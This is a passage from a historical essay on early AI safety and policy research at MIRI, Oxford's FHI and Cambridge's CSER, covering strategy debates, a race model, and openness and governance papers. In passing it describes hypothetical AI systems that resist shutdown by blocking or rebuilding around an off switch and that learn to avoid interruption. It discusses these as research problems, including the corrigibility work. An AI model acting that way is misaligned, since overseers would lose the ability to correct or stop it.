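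The participants spent much of the day discussing whether ordinary AI research would solve the problem without MIRI. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose makers have seen it make people happy thousands of times, though it is actually trying to produce smiles. When it becomes powerful enough to make smiles directly, it covers everything with tiny smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because they thought a system with such a crude grasp of happiness would fail at other things long before it became dangerous.

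Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference, but its makers had misunderstood its goal. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so it or its makers will notice the mistake, but an AI can keep achieving the wrong goal without anything in the world correcting it. If he was right, commercial pressure would make AI systems capable but not necessarily safe.

Steinhardt accepted part of this, but he expected developers to have a strong incentive to specify goals properly well before AI surpassed humans. He mentioned systems that watched an expert drive and inferred what the driver was trying to achieve. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem, Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he expected this still to be true in 30 years. Almost no one was working on it in 2013, but Yudkowsky's forecast proved wrong. Within a few years AI companies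 were employing researchers, including Amodei, to teach systems what people want.

Karnofsky thought the work was too hard for MIRI. He would have preferred to wait for better AI tools to help with the hardest questions, and he wanted a large academic field, comparable to string theory, rather than a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself. Yudkowsky answered that progress might be too fast to leave any time for research once the tools existed. He liked the idea of a field, but could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI and nobody had known how to build a dangerous one five years earlier. He estimated that only about 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals, and the rest was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. If researchers published the engineering work, careless developers could use it too.

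They also disagreed about how to approach academics. Muehlhauser protested that engaging academics was a large part of what he did every day. Karnofsky complained that MIRI pursued whichever academics would pay attention, when it should have been talking to people who worked on AI. Amodei and Steinhardt thought it would be enough to describe a problem clearly in English, because academics know how to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI would have to solve 50% or even 80% of a problem before it could hand over the rest, according to the summary that all five participants approved (MIRI, 2014).

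The Löbian obstacle illustrates a drawback of his approach. Yudkowsky told the guests that it might not be a real obstacle to AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on and gave them a way to start on the broader question of how an AI should reason about itself. Steinhardt had heard him explain this several times and still thought that MIRI considered it a genuine, if minor, difficulty. An AI researcher who made the same mistake might reasonably conclude that MIRI was working on the wrong problem.

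Yudkowsky offered another problem whose point was easier to see: design an AI that does not try to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads an input and halts if it finds a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine the AI runs on, and that an AI pursuing a goal could build another machine without it or block the off button. They eventually agreed that the hard version was important, but not on whether it was the right one to work on yet. In 2014 MIRI released a paper on the subject, *Corrigibility*.

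Steinhardt discussed communication again the following January. MIRI (2014) quoted him as saying that cultural distance kept other researchers away more than the number of unfamiliar steps in MIRI's argument did. He would have started with badly engineered software and society's growing reliance on autonomous systems, and then asked how to avoid unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar article, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited about that framing.

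### Could politicians understand the problem?

Late in the October conversation, Karnofsky said that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to use it in certain ways until everyone was ready. In many of those cases, he said, the government took control. Yudkowsky brought up Leo Szilard, the physicist who prompted Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions. Roosevelt paid attention, which Yudkowsky thought "totally wouldn't happen nowadays".

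Amodei offered the counterexample of the geneticist George Church, who he said had written to President Obama and received $100 million. When Yudkowsky asked if that had really happened, Amodei admitted that he was speaking metaphorically and that Church had done more than write one letter. Karnofsky thought that powerful people would readily support caution about any technology with military implications. Yudkowsky conceded that well-known AI researchers might win $100 million by promising to fend off terrorists, but he was much less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians.

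He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI. He thought the government understood them only up to a point somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology. Amodei disagreed even about biology, because he believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns. According to MIRI's brief account of the broader disagreement, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

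The subject came up again in January 2014 in *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (Karnofsky 2014), where Yudkowsky said that Obama would not read a modern version of Einstein's letter. Karnofsky disagreed, and Muehlhauser asked Yudkowsky for his reasons. Karnofsky argued that a richer society has more institutions and more people with the freedom to think about strange dangers. Yudkowsky said he would expect this in theory but wanted to see evidence for it.

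A few months earlier, MIRI had looked for evidence by asking Jonah Sinick to examine how governments handled problems comparable to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) presents his first findings. Muehlhauser and Sinick listed six features that would make a past case informative, including a threat that arrives at an unpredictable time, little previous experience of it, and policymakers with strong personal reasons to solve the problem.

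Of the cases Sinick examined, the 2008 financial crisis fitted best. It harmed people in power, yet they failed to foresee it or coordinate against it. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal with AI successfully, but he had based his impressions on one book. He also found a possible counterexample in ozone-destroying chemicals, on which governments may have acted surprisingly fast. MIRI drew no confident conclusions.

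When Yudkowsky told his guests that AI was beyond the government, he was relying on intuition and anecdotes, as they were. Also, MIRI had asked only how well governments would cope with AI, in order to decide how much effort AI risk deserved compared with other problems. It had not asked how anyone could help governments cope better.

### The plan of June 2014

A year after the change, Muehlhauser was more confident that it had been right. In its June 2014 plan, MIRI proposed to keep reducing its outreach and leave most of it to FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell and others. It would also hand over most of its strategic research, mainly to FHI, after finishing a few projects.

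Muehlhauser had three pieces of evidence: the technical work had advanced in many areas and showed no sign of running out, the universities' outreach had gone well, and he had heard that AI researchers were beginning to ask what they and their students could do. MIRI was already writing a technical agenda that would answer them. The researchers' questions are the most persuasive evidence because they show how Oxford and Cambridge could create the interest while MIRI supplied the problems. But the report of those questions was hearsay, and Muehlhauser himself was the judge of the technical progress.

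MIRI's three goals for the next 6 to 12 months were to produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more researchers and raise money for both. Most of its recruiting would also help build a wider field, but where the two conflicted, MIRI chose recruiting, because it thought people did this research best as a full-time job and it was the only place that offered such jobs. Eight months earlier, Karnofsky had asked for nearly the opposite.

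### How complete the change was

MIRI's own counts suggest that strategic research continued on a considerable scale. The figures for strategic work include expository work in both years.

| MIRI's output | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical papers and reports | 10 | 14 |
| Strategic papers and book chapters | 12 | 5 |
| Strategic analyses, mostly blog posts | 23 | 15 |
| Interviews with experts | 16 | 54 |

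In 2014 MIRI published about five times as many strategic items as technical ones, but this ratio greatly exaggerates the effort that went into strategy. According to MIRI, an interview took a few hours of staff time, while an in-depth analysis took 10 to 60 hours. The 54 interviews so probably took less than a few months of one person's work. MIRI had begun nearly all of them in 2013 or early 2014, and it gave interviews a lower priority in mid-2014 because each new one seemed to add less.

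Without the interviews, the shift is clear. Strategic papers and analyses fell from 35 to 20, and two of the five papers for 2014 had already appeared in the count for 2013. Technical output rose by more than the totals imply, because seven of the ten items in 2013 were unusually short reports written straight after a single workshop. (The 14 items for 2014 include a series of blog posts, so that figure is a little generous too.)

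MIRI's staffing changed more than its publications did. It began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by the spring of 2015. About 85 people had attended workshops in its MIRIx programme, which paid for independent groups to study MIRI's research problems. Muehlhauser still thought the technical programme had grown too slowly, while the amount of strategic research was close to what he had intended.

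MIRI reduced its strategic research gradually and deliberately, and was willing to do more if someone else paid. In 2015 it was still finishing two large strategic projects. It was also contributing to AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop, for as long as the money reserved for it lasted. In 2013 MIRI had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*, work that its publication counts do not include.

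### The complaint that MIRI neglected strategy

Some of MIRI's supporters thought it had made the wrong choice. The critic who argued with Muehlhauser online in 2013 had commented on an early version of the strategy at Muehlhauser's request. He thought Friendly AI research might do more harm than good. Its problems overlap with those of building any advanced AI, so the people MIRI recruited might speed up dangerous work, and others might join them purely because the puzzles were interesting. He also asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided the research was unsafe.

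He saw no comparable danger in strategy and could not understand why MIRI held workshops on mathematics but made almost no effort to interest people in strategic questions. He was also unconvinced by the argument that mathematics attracts academics more easily, since this is a reason to prefer it only if attracting them to mathematics does about as much good as attracting them to strategy.

Muehlhauser replied that "almost no effort" was wrong, because most of MIRI's publications were about strategy, it had paid Shulman for years to work mainly on that, and Muehlhauser himself wrote analyses and interviewed experts. But new strategic ideas had come to require a lot of work. *Superintelligence* had taken years, and he was not sure that it contained any ideas that would be new to insiders. In MIRI's review of 2013, he later guessed that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to double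 the odds on one important strategic question. Mathematics attracted recruits and academic interest even when it produced no strategic insight.

The critic answered that the public needed the ideas Yudkowsky and Shulman had never written down, rather than ideas that were new to insiders. He found it crazy that those ideas remained in two people's heads. Muehlhauser sympathised. He had tried many times to get the ideas onto paper, but paying people to interview the experts and write up notes had mostly failed. He agreed to post quick, unpolished thoughts on one strategic question to see whether they would start a useful debate, but this did not seem to work.

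Muehlhauser's reply shows that MIRI had not ignored strategy, but it does not answer the worry about speeding up dangerous research. He said that MIRI was concentrating on research it could publish safely, but the critic's point was that nobody can reliably tell in advance which research is safe to publish. The written record from 2013 also supports the critic on unpublished ideas, since MIRI was discouraging newcomers by telling them they were behind on ideas they had no way to read about.

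### Whether MIRI rejected policy work

The dispute was not about policy. The critic wanted more research and discussion about how AI might develop, and he did not ask MIRI to talk to governments. MIRI barely mentioned policy in its plans either. In the April 2013 strategy, the word "policy" appears only in the title of a paper by Bostrom. In June 2014 MIRI assigned outreach and strategic research to other organisations but did not say who should advise ministers or draft rules.

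MIRI did not reject policy engagement in either plan, but it did not assign the work to anyone. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians would understand Friendly AI, which may have made the omission feel natural. But MIRI did not give the failings of governments as a reason for the change, and Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, never endorsed Yudkowsky's view of governments in these conversations. The reasons MIRI did publish would also have counted against policy work. Officials were more likely to take a call from Oxford than from a small charity in Berkeley, and MIRI had experience in mathematics but none in government.

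MIRI set out an explicit division of labour only afterwards, in its spring 2015 review of 2014. The review listed "interfacing with policymakers" among the comparative advantages of FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and others. MIRI wrote that making advanced AI turn out well clearly involved political challenges, and that it had chosen to specialise in the technical ones. It acknowledged that the division was messier in practice, since FHI had done some technical research in 2014 and MIRI had done some outreach.

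Hiring made MIRI's focus on technical research harder to undo. In 2014, it looked for people who liked mathematics and would work on it full-time. When MIRI turned to policy ten years later, a reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited largely for their technical knowledge could adapt.

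## Oxford's first research on AI policy, 2012 to 2016

FHI did not yet have a research centre for AI policy when MIRI left strategy to others. It started its Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre in 2016 and its Governance of AI Program in 2017. The institute had taken up the subject earlier, through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As his chapter on AI grew into that book, a study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and Sandberg recalls that these discussions led to separate research papers.

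The institute also met people who were building AI. In January 2011 it held its first conference on AI and gave participants an early manuscript of the book. The speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a new London company that Google later bought. Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another Oxford conference in 2013.

Contact with developers made it hard to avoid asking whether the first people to build advanced AI would make the effort to build it safely, even if somebody had worked out how.

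### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a small piece of game theory to study this question. FHI issued it as a report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. According to MIRI, Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at the Berkeley institute, so the first Oxford paper on AI competition was partly MIRI's work.

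In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

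A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if enmity is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Enmity is 0.5, and the leader plans a safety level of 0.8. The rival can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it almost a 50% chance of success, worth nearly 0.5. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.4 to the rival, because it has an 80% chance of an outcome the rival values at 0.5. The rival therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to respond.

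The undercutting stops when the leader's safety falls to 0.6. To overtake the leader, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.3. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the rival gains nothing by cutting further. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.3 but an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The two cases involve the same technology and differ only in how much the teams would mind losing.

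### Why more information can be dangerous

Armstrong and his co-authors also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. The second case is plausible because AI researchers know what money and skills they have, but not how hard advanced AI is to build or which approach will lead to it.

The danger also depends on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The model draws each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and a number μ, so differences in skill tend to be large when μ is high. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

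| Situation | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut its safety precautions. A leader may also learn that it is far enough ahead to take every precaution, but this never fully offsets the added danger.

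The last row shows that public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested encouraging teams to share information in such cases and keep it secret in others, though they warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. This advice would be hard to follow, because someone would first have to measure enmity and the importance of skill.

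Adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

The paper's main recommendations were to build trust between nations and groups, agree on common aims, and merge rival teams into joint projects, which are jobs for diplomats, funders and company directors. But in the model, the kind of research MIRI was doing could also reduce the risk. A technical discovery that halved the speed a team loses by being safe would have the same effect as doubling μ. In the table, that would reduce the risk from 67% to 42% for two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities.

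### What the race model leaves out

"Racing to the Precipice" lists several simplifications in its model. Real teams would have only vague information about one another, would dislike some rivals more than others, and would be unsure how safe their own systems were. The paper also excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

A more important limitation is that the model assumes any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to make an advanced AI safe, a single team with no competitors could still cause a disaster. The model therefore shows why teams may not use technical solutions, but not whether anyone will find them.

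The model also assumes that all the teams agree about the danger. A team that thinks the risk is exaggerated may race even against its friends, and improving relations would not slow it down. No government or contract restrains anyone in the model, and precautions only slow teams down, although customers might well prefer a system that does what they want. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations but not as forecasts.

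### The strategy chapters of *Superintelligence*

Most of *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns how a machine far more intelligent than people might arise and why it would be hard to control. In the last two chapters, Bostrom discussed what to do about it. He returned to his 2002 policy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, and added a distinction between two kinds of risk.

A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, lasts as long as humanity remains in a certain condition, so the total danger grows with time. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and does not grow just because people wait. Delay exposes humanity to more state risk but may reduce the step risk by allowing time to prepare. Whether to hurry therefore depends on which of these two effects is larger.

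Bostrom thought that the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. According to the online reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, this was a major reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable. In the same post, Kenzi Amodei objected by citing the "Great Filter", Robin Hanson's idea that something must prevent life from spreading through space, since nobody has seen any sign of this happening. If civilisations often perish at about humanity's present stage, the state risks could be much higher than Bostrom supposed, and delay would be more dangerous.

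The right speed also depends on whose interests count, which technical research can't settle. People alive today will probably die within a century unless advanced technology saves them, so someone who cares mainly about them has a reason to want superintelligence soon. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations can accept a long delay if it makes humanity's survival even slightly more likely.

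Bostrom used the race model to discuss competition and argued for collaboration. He proposed the common principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. Companies could promise to share any extraordinarily large profits, and the promise would cost little while nobody expected such profits. FHI researchers developed this idea into a detailed proposal, the "windfall clause", in 2020.

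Agar (2016), a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, objected in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* to Bostrom's suggestion that people should delay or rethink progress in AI. He granted that AI raises problems nobody can yet solve, but he saw no reason to hold back technology because of problems that people can reasonably expect to solve. This is a fair point about the control of AI if researchers have plenty of time. It is much weaker against the race model, in which competitors decline to use a solution that already exists.

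The book also interested people who studied science policy. Brundage, then at a policy centre at Arizona State University, reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) and connected it with "responsible innovation", the study of how to steer a technology while it is still developing. He joined FHI in July 2016.

### Should AI developers be open?

In December 2015 a group that included Elon Musk announced OpenAI, a research organisation that promised to share its work. Bostrom found no academic paper on whether such openness would benefit the world, so he wrote one. FHI released it as a technical report in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017.

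Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguished the control problem, which technical alignment research tries to solve, from the political problem of ensuring that the people and institutions who gain power from AI use it for the common good. The political problem is close to the subject of AI governance. Bostrom judged openness by its effects on both problems.

In the short term, he thought almost any openness was beneficial, because more people could use existing software at little cost. He worried about the last stage before superintelligence. In the terms of the race model, openness reduces the lead, because developers with the same algorithms and source code differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front.

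If making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a competitor pass. A similar problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Bostrom expected that a large enough group of competitors would include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

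Musk had argued that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best defence against its misuse. Bostrom agreed that openness would make a small group less likely to keep the benefits for itself. But he doubted that having many AI systems would make any of them easier to control. Systems built from shared code might all have the same flaw, and competition among modern humans had not protected the other human species that once lived alongside them.

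He also worried that openness would make a "singleton" less likely. This is his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a dictatorship. He thought the world might need one if a future weapon turned out to be cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against. A reader who fears tyranny more than accidents could accept all these predictions and still favour openness.

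People who worked on AI safety disagreed about this themselves. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, called Bostrom's paper thorough but considered many people's fear of concentrating the power to create advanced AI justified. She asked which aspects of the research should be open and which closed. Bostrom had also answered that question case by case:

- Developers should share safety techniques, as long as this does not reveal too much else.
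- They should also be open about their goals and how they govern themselves, since competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to race.
- Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps governments and the public prepare, but it may intensify the race.
- Openness about science and source code is most dangerous near the end. Early on it does less harm, because the information would probably have spread anyway.

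The last point suggests that a developer should start open and become secret later. But if it reserves the right to become secret, nobody can rely on its promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for wanting openness. Bostrom saw this difficulty within months of OpenAI's launch, and OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its most advanced models.

Bostrom was also less pessimistic about controlling hardware than Yudkowsky had been in 2008. He pointed out that governments can control computing power to some extent, but any small group might make a breakthrough in algorithms. Openness would therefore tend to favour states and rich companies if progress depended on hardware, and small groups if it depended on one final idea. He did not know which was more likely.

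In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) called the political problem the "governance problem", a name that remained in use. His slides quoted the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had expected to beat DeepMind's program "by a near landslide" and said he was speechless after losing to it.

### What superintelligence would change about policy

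Bostrom also worked with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later wrote FHI's research agenda on AI governance, and Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had started at the institute as a volunteer doing basic office work. The three first circulated their joint paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, in 2016. They addressed it to states, technology companies, investors and non-governmental organisations, which were unlikely to share a political philosophy.

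Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn therefore asked how superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. The revised version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), explains this method most fully. In its example, someone currently gives economic equality a certain weight, *X*. If superintelligence creates special circumstances *Y*, the person should give equality a new weight, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount to everyone's *X*. A socialist and a libertarian would then both care more about equality than before, but the socialist would still care more.

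The paper compared this to a vector field, which can be pictured as a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move. The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. The paper also left out changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, if AI gave two countries stronger reasons to attack each other, the general lesson would be to attack more, which would help neither.

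One pattern they found concerns who should benefit from AI. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction, so fairness requires that she also share the gains. Economic growth from AI would also make sharing easier. Paying everyone in the world $40,000 a year with 5% of global output would require an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. But Hanson has estimated that an economy of human-level machines could double every year or even every month.

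According to the paper, whether the powerful were generous at all would matter more in such a rich world than how generous they were. If one country could give everybody an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, the important thing would be to make sure that it gave something.

Other recommendations concerned the conscious digital minds that people might one day create. A government should prevent their mistreatment. But if digital minds could copy themselves and every copy had a vote, anyone with enough money could win an election by making copies. A democracy would have to restrict copying, deny some persons an equal vote, or accept this outcome.

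Governments might also need to make decisions much faster than treaties normally allow, and their leaders would need to understand the technology themselves. The paper called for a way to prevent a catastrophe if ordinary cooperation failed, which might require a singleton, intensive global surveillance or the suppression of dangerous knowledge.

Yet Bostrom and colleagues also worried that advanced AI could undermine consent, accountability and political participation. For example, a "super-persuader" might talk almost anybody into almost anything, so a person's agreement would no longer show that a deal was fair. A state probably could not acquire emergency powers over the whole world without endangering some of the same principles, and listing both the powers and the principles as desirable does not settle which should take priority.

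The reader's summary *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* stresses that the paper is not a policy proposal, and the authors said that concrete options would need more work. In 2016 the paper was more useful to researchers, who could turn almost every item into a project, than to a minister, who could have done little with it. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, was among those who commented on it.

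### How Oxford rewarded policy relevance

FHI's contact with governments began with the risks of technology in general. In 2014 Bostrom and six others, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, published *Unprecedented technological risks*. The same year, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote a chapter on managing existential risk from emerging technology for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. Both are in FHI's *Archived Papers*. Neither title mentions AI, which was probably sensible when few officials were thinking about superintelligence. The chapter put existential risk into a government publication, but it was only six pages long, and its inclusion does not show that ministers acted on it.

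AI became more prominent in 2015. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations on 7 October, during the 70th General Assembly, about international security and the emergence of AI. In 2016 he gave a seminar at the Bank of England. FHI also ran the Global Priorities Project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, to study how governments should set priorities and deal with unprecedented technological risks. The project organised a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry, which led to a January 2017 report on diplomacy and existential risk.

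The Martin School had encouraged such work for years by asking its researchers what difference their findings could make. Between 2012 and 2014 it also gave FHI £1.2 million for a programme on long-range technological change and its possible effects on society. As part of that programme, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many jobs machines might take over. Many people cited their figure of 47%, though Sandberg says many also misunderstood it. The school continued their research in a programme on technology and employment, and later in one on the future of work.

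The national assessment of British universities gave Oxford another reason to value FHI's influence. Oxford, like Cambridge, submitted a case study under philosophy. The case study, *AI*, covers effects from 2014 to 2020. Its strongest claim about AI policy before 2017 concerns Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher who testified to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in March 2016. It links his testimony with the committee's recommendation of a standing Commission on AI, which would establish principles for AI and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit its progress. That year, MIRI advised the White House against broad regulation.

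Cotton-Barratt may well have influenced the committee, but a committee hears from many witnesses, and the university benefited from claiming the recommendation as a result of its research. The university's case study also claims that *Superintelligence* reached more than 7 million people online. But the views it reports for Bostrom's TED talk, 4.8 million on one site and 2.2 million on another, add up to 7 million, and some people probably watched more than once. The sales figure of over 250,000 copies in 31 languages is better evidence that the book found an unusually large audience.

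### Technical research at Oxford

MIRI had said it specialised in the technical side of the problem, but FHI worked on that side too. FHI hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Armstrong was also the first author of the race model, so he studied both how to make an AI safe and whether competing developers would take the trouble to do so.

Armstrong had already proposed a method called utility indifference in a 2010 report. Suppose an AI expects to score 10 points if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off. It has a reason to disable the switch. If being switched off earned it 12 points, it would have a reason to press the switch itself. If shutdown is worth exactly 10 points, the AI gains nothing by preventing it or causing it. The method therefore adds a bonus to shutdown that always equals the difference between the scores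 the AI would otherwise expect from running and from being switched off.

But an AI that does not care whether anyone uses the switch also has no reason to keep it working. It might let the switch break, or build a new AI without one. Armstrong, of Oxford, explored these difficulties with Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI in *Corrigibility*, which they presented at a workshop of a major AI conference in 2015. They examined several ways to make an AI accept shutdown and found none that met all their requirements. Yudkowsky had put much the same problem to his guests in October 2013.

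Armstrong also studied "oracles" with Sandberg and Bostrom. These are AI systems that only answer questions and have no other contact with the world. Eric Drexler, an engineer who joined FHI in 2011, wrote a report in 2015 on how to safely get solutions from a superintelligent system.

Unlike MIRI's technical research, some of FHI's dealt with learning methods that companies were already using. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied what happens when people often interrupt a system that learns from rewards. They imagined a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, somebody has to stop the robot and bring it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, which its owners never intended. In a paper for a conference in June 2016, they showed that some common learning methods already avoid this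 problem and that others need only small changes.

Orseau expected DeepMind and FHI to work together again, according to the University of Oxford. In Sandberg's account, FHI's researchers began publishing regularly at AI conferences partly out of interest and partly because many practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

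## Cambridge's entry into AI policy, 2012 to 2018

Cambridge's centre, CSER, was founded in November 2012 to study extreme risks, including those from climate change, disease, war and new technology. Its founders then needed more than two years to raise money and hire people, and Oxford's institute was ten years old before CSER had much of a research staff. AI was only one of CSER's subjects, and the centre entered AI policy largely through joint projects with Oxford.

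### From an announcement to a research staff

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did much of the work of setting up CSER after it was announced. He came to Oxford in 2011, while finishing a doctorate on the evolution of genomes, and acted as a deputy director of FHI until April 2015. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, FHI grew from 5 to 16 full-time staff in that time. He began working on CSER in 2013 and became its executive director in October 2014, about six months before he gave up his Oxford post.

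The founders already had posts or careers elsewhere, but new researchers needed salaries. Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists four grants that he held with others around 2015. The largest, £1.8 million, was for developing methods to manage risks from new technology. Two others paid for related research on high-impact technologies (£0.8 million) and work on technological risk and the environment (£0.3 million). Only the fourth, a £1 million grant that Cambridge shared with Oxford, was specifically for AI policy.

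Shahar Avin, who later led CSER's best-known work on AI, arrived in September 2015. Catherine Rhodes, Simon Beard and Adrian Currie followed in the first half of 2016, and Haydn Belfield in January 2017.

CSER was in contact with officials before it had this staff, although those officials had not yet asked much about AI. In September 2014 its advisers spent a day with German policymakers and the leaders of German research networks, with AI and biotechnology on the agenda. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a case study on policy and existential risk for the British chief scientific adviser's 2014 report, to which two Oxford researchers also contributed. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV, the British government had requested *Unprecedented technological risks*, the brief he wrote that year with Bostrom and others, and the online version is redacted.

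### A research centre shared with Oxford

The £1 million came from the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that the institute received nearly 300 applications and awarded nearly $7 million. The joint centre received $1.5 million, the largest grant. Three other Oxford projects won funding, which may explain why Sandberg gives FHI's total as $1.8 million.

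Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. They developed it in 2015, and it produced its first papers in 2016. Kumar (2016) reproduces the proposal for the centre in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*. The applicants wanted to develop policies that governments and companies could adopt to reduce the long-term risks of AI. They argued that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after the technology. They also argued that safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put into practice, so work on them had to start before the technology existed.

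The centre was meant to combine technical and political expertise. Cecilia Tilli of FHI said the grant programme was letting policy analysts enter the field for the first time. That December, *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* advertised four research posts, at least one of them apparently at the new centre, and invited applications from people in computer science, mathematics, economics, technology policy and philosophy. CSER planned to hire an AI policy researcher the following spring.

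The three papers Kumar lists each had an Oxford author: Bostrom's paper on openness, Orseau and Armstrong's on interrupting AI systems, and a draft by Toby Ord on the atomic bomb. Ord compared the bomb's development with that of AI, looking at secrecy, competition between states and scientists' role in controlling a dangerous technology. In other early work, he suggested that rational competitors might have strong reasons to avoid a race, a more hopeful conclusion than that of the Oxford race model.

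The centre also held two workshops. One, in May 2016, covered technical control and whether countries could build advanced AI together, as they had built the International Space Station. The other dealt with classifying risks, international governance and surveillance. Eight further projects were under way, including a study of how small disasters might serve as warnings and a paper on decision theory with researchers at MIRI.

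Oxford did most of this work. Cambridge appears in the list of projects only because it was setting up another institute. The joint centre remained far from its goal of producing policies that governments could adopt. In 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher in the Governance of AI Program, which grew out of the centre, said the team did not yet have robust recommendations for the near term.

### The Leverhulme Centre and present-day AI

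In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million for a second, much larger institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) developed the proposal with Cambridge's humanities research centre, but the new institute was to be independent of both (CSER, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, 2015). Huw Price directed the institute, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led its Oxford branch, Stuart Russell its Berkeley branch and Murray Shanahan its branch at Imperial College London.

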